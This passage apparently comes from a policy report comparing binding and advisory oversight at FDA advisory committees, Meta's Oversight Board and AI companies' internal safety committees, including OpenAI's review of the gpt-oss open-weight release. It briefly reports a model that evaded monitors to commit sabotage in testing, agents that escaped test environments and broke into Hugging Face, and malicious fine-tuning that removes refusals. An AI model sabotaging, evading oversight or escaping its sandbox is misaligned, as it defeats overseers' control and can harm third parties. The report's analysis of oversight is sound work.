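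His point about the workload is fair, and the health department later said that companies had complained of the cost. But a rejection letter appears only after the decision, and only for drugs that the agency turned down. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that a meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides. Some companies also wanted meetings. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that at least three companies said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind.

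In 2025, the FDA went against its advisory committees after three of seven meetings, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs that its advisers had opposed and rejected one that they had supported. It may have become more willing to overrule its advisers, but seven meetings are too few to tell. If the chance of disagreement had stayed at 16%, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would still happen about 9% of the time.

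Makary also held discussions with what the FDA called expert panels, whose members he largely chose. A July 2025 panel discussed the prominent warning on hormone treatments for menopause, a warning he wanted removed. Critics said that nearly all the speakers agreed with him and that the public could not comment. In November, the FDA announced that the warning would be removed. According to RAPS, Daval and Kesselheim argued that these panels seem designed to gain the legitimacy of an advisory committee without the risk of unwelcome independent advice. They think a court might find that the panels violate the 1972 law.

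No drug committee met between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca applications. McKenzie reported in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that the committee voted 6 to 3 against one application and 7 to 1 for the other. Makary left the agency soon afterwards, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings.

Two votes in late July concerned treatments that the FDA had already rejected. BioWorld reported that the cell and gene therapy committee voted 9 to 3 that the data did not show that Capricor's treatment for a muscle-wasting disease was effective. The committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial results for Replimune's skin cancer therapy, which the FDA had turned down twice, were clinically meaningful. The first vote supported the agency's earlier scepticism and the second undercut it, and the public would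 have had neither under Tidmarsh's policy.

The agency also chooses who gives the verdict. That committee had only four standing members shortly before the July meetings, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, so the FDA had to fill most of the seats for them. It did not have to name the members until two days beforehand.

The same month, another committee considered easing restrictions on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its members included experts who promote these drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they are safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA follows that advice, the decision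 will count as agreement in the next set of statistics.

On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit new committee members, which may fill the empty seats. But according to GAO, Congress's auditor, the agency has still not finalised guidance on how it decides whether members with financial conflicts may take part, more than 13 years after a law required that guidance.

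European officials have less control than FDA officials over when they receive a committee's advice and who gives it. Every application for an EU-wide licence goes to the medicines committee, whether or not the Commission wants its opinion, and the member states nominate most of the committee's members. The Commission must explain any departure from the committee's advice, a duty it could avoid if it were free not to ask. The House bill on the American reactor committee would let the nuclear commissioners choose when to ask for advice, as FDA officials already can.

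## Meta's Oversight Board, with binding rulings and advisory recommendations

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has an Oversight Board with both binding and advisory authority. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post. It can also recommend changes to the company's rules, but Meta may refuse them. Because the same panel uses both powers with the same company, they can be compared somewhat more fairly than the powers of drug advisers and biosafety committees, which work under different laws and judge different hazards.

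Facebook, now Meta, announced the board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low. The board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members include academics, media veterans and people from civil society. They judge speech, unlike panels that review experiments or reactors, and Meta can usually correct a mistake by restoring or removing the post.

### How a case reaches the board

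The board's powers come from a charter (Oversight Board, 2023) and more detailed bylaws, which the board revised in June 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025). Users with an active account can appeal to the board over a post they wrote or reported. They must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then have 15 days to go to the board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.

A committee of board members chooses among these requests, and Meta cannot make the board take a case. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects, then deliberates in private. The panel decides whether Meta followed its own content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. The whole board sees the draft ruling, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

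The committee normally has up to 90 days to select a case, and the panel aims to rule within another 90. In urgent cases the board can rule within 30 days. Meta's decision stands in the meantime, so a post may stay up for months before the board orders its removal. A panel reviewing the release of model weights would have to rule before publication.

### What Meta must do

| | Ruling | Recommendation or policy advisory opinion |
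|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular post and, in a 2026 pilot, an account | Meta's rules and how it enforces them |
| Meta's duty | Carry it out within 7 days | Respond in public within 60 days |
| Grounds for not following it | Carrying it out could break the law | Any |

The board can order Meta to restore a post the company took down, as well as to remove one it left up. This is a stronger power than a biosafety committee has, since a committee can stop an experiment but cannot make anyone perform it.

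The legal exception gives governments some control over what the board can decide. The board cannot hear a case if the post is unlawful in a country connected with the post and a ruling to allow it could lead to government action against Meta. Meta decides whether this rule applies but must give the board its reasons. When the board orders a post restored, Meta's lawyers also check whether the company is legally required to block it.

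After a ruling on a post, Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it applies the ruling to them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The charter sets no penalty for ignoring a ruling, so the board depends on Meta's contractual promises and the embarrassment a public refusal would cause.

Meta's duty to respond to the board's recommendations within 60 days resembles the duty to give reasons in European drug law, but it is weaker. Neither the charter nor the bylaws set a standard for Meta's reasons, and no court compares them with the board's.

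### Who decides what counts as implemented

The board had published more than 200 decisions by December 2025, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The share that overturned Meta is a poor guide to the board's independence, because the board looks for doubtful cases and also issues summary decisions, in which Meta has already admitted its mistake before the board rules.

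Meta's compliance is harder to measure for recommendations than for rulings. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. It had committed to implementing "or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them, so that figure includes recommendations it has only agreed to consider.

The board's own figure is similar but measures something else. Its data team tracks each recommendation and asks Meta for proof that it was carried out. In December 2025 the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. A few months earlier, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) had given 74%, but for "implementation or progress". Unless Meta finished almost all its outstanding work in between, the later figure probably includes unfinished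 work too.

Meta also publishes the status of the recommendations it is still working on. An appendix from Meta covers 89 of them for the second half of 2025:

| Meta's status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Meta marks a recommendation "complete" when it has finished work on it, even if it has not done everything the board asked. Meta described all eight completed transparency recommendations as implemented "in part".

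In one of them, the board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older Meta tool for following posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The board would consider this done once Meta shared a list of the former users and showed that at least 75% had received access in time. Meta built a new application portal, refused to share the list for privacy reasons and marked the item complete. The board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers found the new tool adequate for their work. Meta pointed to improvements in the tool, reported no survey results and closed that item as well.

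In its 2021 case on Donald Trump, the board also recommended that Facebook publish the number of accounts it restricts, with reasons, by region and country. Meta closed the recommendation more than four years later by pointing to reports that EU law requires it to publish on member states. The board may have asked for the data first, but the EU requirement probably had more to do with its publication.

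An outsider should therefore treat both percentages as rough. They also give a request for a clearer web page the same weight as a request to change how Meta treats threats by heads of government.

### The Trump suspension

On 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook suspended President Trump indefinitely. It then asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not allow indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty within its rules. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, and it let Trump return in early 2023.

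The public had expected the board to settle whether Trump could return, so Platformer's criticism that it "punted that decision back to Meta" is partly fair. But the board accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a penalty with no standards and then asking others to resolve it. If the board had invented a penalty, Facebook could have blamed the board for it. The ruling instead limited what the company could do and left it responsible for the choice.

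Facebook also controlled part of the evidence. It declined to answer some of the board's questions, including some about how its design had spread Trump's posts. The bylaws let Meta decline when it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, or when legal, privacy or safety concerns prevent disclosure.

The board's advice in the case had a longer-lasting effect than its ruling. The board recommended a policy for handling crises, and in August 2022 Meta adopted one that it can activate during wars, riots and disputed elections.

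### The prime minister of Cambodia

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. In June the board overruled Meta and ordered the video removed. It also recommended that Meta immediately suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for six months, citing his record of intimidating opponents.

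Meta took the video down, as it had to, but refused to suspend him, according to Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia’s former Prime Minister*. It argued that suspending him outside its normal enforcement system would be inconsistent with its policies. It also declined to clarify part of its rules on public figures.

This is the cleanest comparison between binding and advisory authority in any of the cases so far. The same panel gave the same company two instructions about the same man on the same day, and Meta followed only the binding one. But the advisory instruction was also riskier to follow. Removing the video changed little because it had been online for more than five months, whereas suspending a head of government's account could have provoked his government to retaliate. Cambodia barred the board's members from the country over the ruling.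 Meta might have removed the video even on non-binding advice, so the case can't show how much of its compliance came from the binding rule.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. These changes affected far more speech than all the board's rulings combined, and Meta did not need the board's agreement to make them. Platformer reported that the announcement surprised the board.

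The board's first statement welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking, but in April it criticized Meta for acting "hastily". It recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, and publish the results. Meta reported that it was still "assessing feasibility" at the end of 2025.

Meta asked the board for advice on Community Notes, and the board accepted the request in November 2025. Turner's (2026) *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes the question as what Meta should consider when it introduces the notes in other countries. By choosing that question, the company obtained advice on expansion without reopening the decision it had already made in the United States.

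Meta can also affect future binding rulings by rewriting its policies, because the board judges posts against them. The board can cite human rights norms against a new policy, but it can only recommend that Meta change it back. After Meta changed its rules in January, a divided board upheld the company's decisions to leave up posts in two cases about anti-transgender rhetoric.

### The first account ban

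Users have complained to the board about disabled accounts since it started work, but its binding power did not cover their appeals. In the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a member writes that the board's "hands were tied" until Meta invited it to consider a pilot case. The pilot case was the first permanent ban to reach the board, as the Trump case had concerned a suspension.

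The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), decided on 4 June, upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and its removal of five posts. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta examined those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it then disabled the account.

The board also criticised how Meta bans people in general. It found the rules unclear, said that Meta had reviewed the threats too slowly, and noted that the company had no intermediate penalty, such as a long suspension, for a serious violation. The board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who said that Meta had banned them by mistake and that they could not reach a human being. Some wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual abuse material.

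The pilot did not test their complaints. Meta chose a case in which the account holder had threatened violence, and the board agreed with the company, so nobody yet knows whether Meta would restore an account on the board's order. Meta may have had a good reason for its choice, since the user also posted political speech and under the bylaws the company is supposed to refer difficult cases. But the case of a wrongly banned user would have been a harder test, and such users still cannot appeal to the board under the current charter and bylaws.

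The board's proposals for better treatment of banned users are recommendations. They include a dashboard that would show people their violations, appeal options and the part AI played in moderating their posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to respond to the advice later.

### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

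Facebook planned this division between binding and advisory authority from the beginning. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) reported that the company would treat the board's judgments on individual posts as binding but use its own policy process to decide whether to apply them more widely.

Critics object that the binding power covers only small matters. People publish billions of posts a day on Meta's platforms, and the board has ruled on a few hundred in total. Dawn reported that Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a Brussels campaign group, told AFP that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster and have power over how the platforms work. He thinks moderation has got worse since the board began.

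Paolo Carozza, a law professor and one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much in themselves. He argues that a case lets the board raise a wider problem. The board uses a post to show how a rule fails, then recommends a better rule, and Meta has to answer in public.

Some evidence suggests that advice Meta accepts can affect many more people than a binding ruling does. After the board ruled on an Iranian protest slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", Meta allowed it in the context of the protests. Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% on the pages, groups and accounts that the board tracked. Meta also followed most of the board's advice on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr" that had caused more removals than any other single word. The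 number of daily posts that contained it and drew more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. The board published these figures itself, and news events could account for some of the increases.

Carozza's defence is weaker when Meta has a strong interest in refusing a recommendation. The board's recommendations have led to clearer notices, AI labels and narrower bans on particular words. These changes burden Meta somewhat but do not threaten its business or its relations with Washington. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, gave it a C but thinks it was still worth setting up, because campaigners and governments previously had to know somebody at Facebook to be heard.

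The board reports that Meta has honoured all its decisions on particular posts. This is weak evidence that binding authority would work on larger questions, because Meta chose what the board could decide and is unlikely to have promised to obey a panel on matters where it expected to want to refuse.

### The trust and the limits on scope

Meta funds the board through irrevocable grants to a trust, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trustees formally appoint the board's members and may not remove them for their content decisions. But Meta chooses the trustees and decides whether to renew the funding.

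Meta funded the board with $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. On 28 May 2026 the board announced that Meta would fund it through 2028, but did not disclose the amount (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*). Klonick thinks short funding periods make members less willing to push back, since many of them would rather not lose a "very nice paycheck", but nobody has shown that money changed a particular ruling.

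Meta's control over which subjects the board can review probably matters more. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, private messages, Marketplace listings and intellectual property disputes unless Meta decides otherwise. They list advertisements among the things users may be able to appeal in the future. Platformer reported that Meta's internal projections attributed $16 billion of its 2024 revenue to scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of the critical reporting of that year, but the board can't settle such disputes if its binding power doesn't cover advertisements.

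Amending the bylaws' chapter on Meta to remove one of the board's powers requires the consent of two-thirds of the board's members. The board cannot expand its powers under the charter without Meta's agreement. Carozza told Engadget that Meta and the board had discussed account bans for well over a year before the pilot.

### Work for AI companies

Since the beginning, the board has wanted other companies to use its services. In December 2025 it acknowledged that no other social media platform had set up similar oversight. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* quotes Carozza describing "really preliminary" conversations with technology companies about chatbots and other generative AI. In March 2026 Meta still described an industry-wide role for the board as a future possibility.

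The board's work on AI so far concerns what people post. It pressed Meta to label AI-generated images and videos, which the company began to do in 2024. In a 2026 ruling, it ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Neither task involves judging whether a model is safe to release, which is the job of safety committees at some AI companies.

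An AI company could not simply copy Meta's division between small binding decisions and large advisory ones. Meta can easily obey a ruling on one post because the post is one of billions. Releasing a model's weights is also a single decision, but it may be the developer's most important one that year. A company that followed Meta's precedent would probably want only advice about it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and the charter gives the Oversight Board no say in such releases.

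## Safety committees inside AI companies

Large AI developers have set up their own panels to judge whether a new model is safe to release. Usually the panel advises and executives decide. OpenAI also has a committee of directors that can stop a release, and in October 2025 the company promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep that power. The promise covers OpenAI's most valuable products, while the binding power of Meta's Oversight Board covers only posts and, in one pilot, an account.

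### From test results to a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI's own progress. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

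The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads the test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, so the group's role is advisory. The group has final authority only to decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

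OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may redact them, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. An outsider might therefore read OpenAI's reasons for releasing a model without learning that its advisers had opposed the release. The group may seek independent expert opinions but does not have to.

Under OpenAI's framework, publishing an existing model's weights can require a fresh review. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers are also supposed to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new material, because attackers will be able to do the same. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. That last condition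 would be hard to meet if OpenAI published the weights, since users can strip out most protections.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new Californian and European rules. OpenAI describes the older framework as the foundation and the new one as its application to legal requirements. Critics have noted that the new framework is narrower. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, objects that it does not give the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI risks legal penalties for violating the new framework, but the advisory group's role rests mainly on the company's own policy.

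### The conditions from California and Delaware

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees the executives' decisions. Its power became a legal issue when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions.

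The California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a signed memorandum dated 27 October. The next day the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced largely the same terms. On safety they require that:

- the committee remain part of the nonprofit, which keeps control of the company and appoints its directors;
- a contract give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security;
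- the committee be able to demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's thresholds would allow it;
- directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide on safety and security;
- the committee's chair sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, with the right to attend the company's board meetings.

The contract and the power to halt releases matter most here. The committee can block a release even if the Safety Advisory Group finds that the model is below a threshold or the executives consider the safeguards sufficient, but its approval does not oblige OpenAI to release anything. This veto covers publication of weights as well as access through OpenAI's servers, because the memorandum refers to the release of models in general.

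OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed the authority its safety committee already had, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The agreements also made that authority harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's powers.

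### Who could overrule the committee

The Decoder listed four members when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024: Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. It still had four members in November 2025.

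Only one of these members is an AI researcher, so the committee is more like a company's audit committee than a panel of scientists advising on reactors. It needs other people to run the tests and explain the results. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company does AI research and "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

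If OpenAI has signed the contract that the memorandum describes, its executives cannot lawfully release a model that the committee has halted. The contract is not public, though the attorney general was to receive a copy. The nonprofit's full board, however, could presumably narrow the committee's powers or replace its members. The board granted those powers in a written resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum requires it to give notice of changes but not to get the attorney general's consent.

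California's attorney general could then take the nonprofit to court. The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In practice, enforcement depends on two elected officials learning about a problem and acting on it.

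The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. A majority of the committee can therefore come from directors who also owe duties to the company. OpenAI had to add a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. By September it had appointed two new directors, but each sits on both boards and runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions is meant to deal with this conflict, but outsiders cannot check what a director considered.

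### Two known delays, and three decisions without a name

For a while nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had, citing confidentiality. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had just called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

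In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, is critical of OpenAI and had little reason to flatter the committee.

This testimony weakens Weissman's objection, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the executives never resisted, the delays also do not show what would happen if a refusal cost the company a great deal. Kolter described no conflict as awkward as Meta's refusal to follow the Oversight Board's advice on the Cambodian prime minister's account.

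OpenAI later made three much bigger decisions. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Later that month, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it rewrote the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

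On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the successor back.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided, according to public accounts | The committee's reported part |
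|---|---|---|
| Limits on work with Astra, August | OpenAI, with no person or body named | None |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, September | OpenAI, with no person or body named | None |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, with no person or body named | None for this model |

No public source shows the committee using its power in any of these cases, though it may still have played a role. Its approval right suggests that it at least allowed the September release, and executives may have slowed down in August because they expected the committee to insist on it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the committee forced the pause or heard about it afterwards.

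OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes the general procedure loosely. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording fits poorly with the approval right in the California memorandum, although the post does not change that contract.

Readers would most want the committee's reasons for the September release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned and harder to trick than its predecessor. It also reported that, when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could sometimes commit sabotage without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI considered the overall result good enough. The committee could have disagreed even if every threshold allowed the release, but the overview mentions neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group.

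The committee also had few standards for judging the executives' decisions. The 2025 framework sets no safeguards for Critical models and requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified some. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain complained in September that the company had designated Astra as Critical without doing so and was improvising the protections. OpenAI could reply that it paused work, strengthened its security and published what it had done, which is much of what the rule was for. But a committee will find it hard to refuse approval if it has to judge safeguards by standards the executives write during the emergency.

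Another gap is that harm can occur long before anyone has to approve a release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July. The company has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew that agents had escaped their test environments in the preceding months. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of development as well as release, so it had the authority to ask about those escapes, but its part-time directors could do so only if they had heard of them.

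### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The release is the best-documented case of a developer taking outside advice on publishing model weights.

OpenAI had already delayed the release in July, when Altman wrote on X that the team needed more time for safety tests and to review high-risk areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire the model later. Altman announced the delay as the company's own choice, and no public account links it to either of the committee's two formal requests.

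Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker to find out what such an attacker could do with the weights, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's own closed models.

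The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, other open-weight models already came close to the altered gpt-oss on most tests, so the paper concluded that the release might add slightly, but not substantially, to what open models could do. According to the model card, the technical document OpenAI published with the weights, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even determined fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss-120b to High. The card does not describe any role for the Safety and Security Committee.

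This is a sensible way to test a release that nobody can undo. Testers assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and estimate how bad the result would be. If OpenAI's own engineers, using the company's data and computers, cannot make the model dangerous enough to reach the threshold, most outsiders probably cannot either.

The test measures only what testers could get the model to do at the time. OpenAI's own framework treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what later users may achieve. Someone can apply better methods to gpt-oss in 2028, and OpenAI will be unable to respond. The comparison with o3 also assumes that OpenAI classified o3 correctly, and the comparison with other open models has the problem described earlier, that a series of small increases can add up.

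Kolter co-authored *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which uses gpt-oss-120b as its example of a release that OpenAI could not reverse. People were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

The same paper notes that filtering dangerous material out of the training data did not work well when Wallace and colleagues examined it for gpt-oss. Other researchers have had better results filtering biology material. A panel therefore could not treat a developer's statement that it had filtered the data as proof that the model was safe to publish.

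### What the outside experts changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the malicious fine-tuning method: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to the model card, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers.

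OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory procedures to make the altered model better at the practical work that amateurs often fail at. It also wrote a new troubleshooting test with questions that could not have been in the model's training data, replaced an outdated virology test, and explained more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

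The urgent requests that OpenAI turned down included two about its tests. The reviewers wanted it to run more of the tests with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and make repeated attempts. OpenAI had already done this for some tests and expected little from repeating the rest. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to stop relying on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, to decide whether a model had reached High, because the questions covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA because it thought the test still gave an important signal and that removing it would leave a gap.

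These reasons are short, but no rule required OpenAI to give any. By publishing the number of recommendations it had rejected, the company voluntarily accepted a small duty to explain itself. Readers can see that the advice changed the tests, but nobody can tell whether it could have changed the decision to publish the weights, because OpenAI asked the experts only about its method. If all three had thought the release was a mistake, they would have had no formal way to say so.

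The review also came early enough that the researchers could still retrain the model. A panel that received only the finished paper could have criticised the missing laboratory data but not easily supplied it.

No later open-weight release seems to have come with a public account of outside advice as specific as this one.

### What a panel would usually have in front of it

Most open-weight releases come with much less evidence than gpt-oss did. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) argues that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which miss risks that arise once anyone can download the weights. It proposes four evaluation approaches suited to those risks and uses them as criteria to review the 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met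 all four criteria, and most met none.

Stephen Casper, one of RAND's four authors, also led the paper that Kolter co-wrote, which explains why ordinary tests are inadequate for models that people can download. A closed model often has filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anyone who downloads a model can switch such filters off, so a test run with them on measures protection that users can remove. Testers therefore need to attack the model as an adversary would, including by fine-tuning it, and report what it can do afterwards.

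A panel would have lacked some or all of this evidence for most of the models in RAND's review. Some developers may have run tests that they did not publish, and a panel with the power to demand documents might obtain them. But if the tests were never run, a panel with binding authority would have to refuse release because evidence was missing or approve it without that evidence. An advisory panel would be in an easier position, since it could report that the developer had not done the tests.

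The result also suggests that expert judgment may be less scarce than detailed evidence for experts to review. OpenAI's three reviewers could make 22 specific recommendations because the company had already built an altered model, run the tests and written up the method. They would have had much less to say about an ordinary set of benchmark scores.

### Who has the last word elsewhere

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate for release. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, received reports. The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, so it could eventually replace people who made bad decisions, but the policy did not let it veto the release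 of a particular model.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. According to Axios, the company argued that the world could be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The argument may be right, but Anthropic was free to decide that for itself, which shows how easily a company can change a promise of this kind.

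Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires one of Google's internal governance bodies to find the written safety case adequate before the general release of any model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The reviewers work for the company whose model they are judging, but they have more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations.

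OpenAI's committee is more independent than any of these decision-makers in one respect, because OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it weakens the committee, and the attorney general can take the company to court. Google and Anthropic can rewrite their release procedures on their own. OpenAI is also the only one of the three companies where a group of directors is known to have formally asked for a model to be delayed, though Kolter disclosed the request only because he was a witness in a lawsuit.

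## Government panels and proposals for AI model releases

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic adopted or agreed to their safety reviews, but a government body would not need a developer's consent to review a model. In December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required developers to get a public body's approval before publishing an AI model's weights, and the experts who advised governments could only comment. The European Commission could order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the US Commerce Department's June order on two Anthropic models had shown that export controls could have a similar effect. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government refuse a release in advance, but none had become law.

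### The EU's scientific panel

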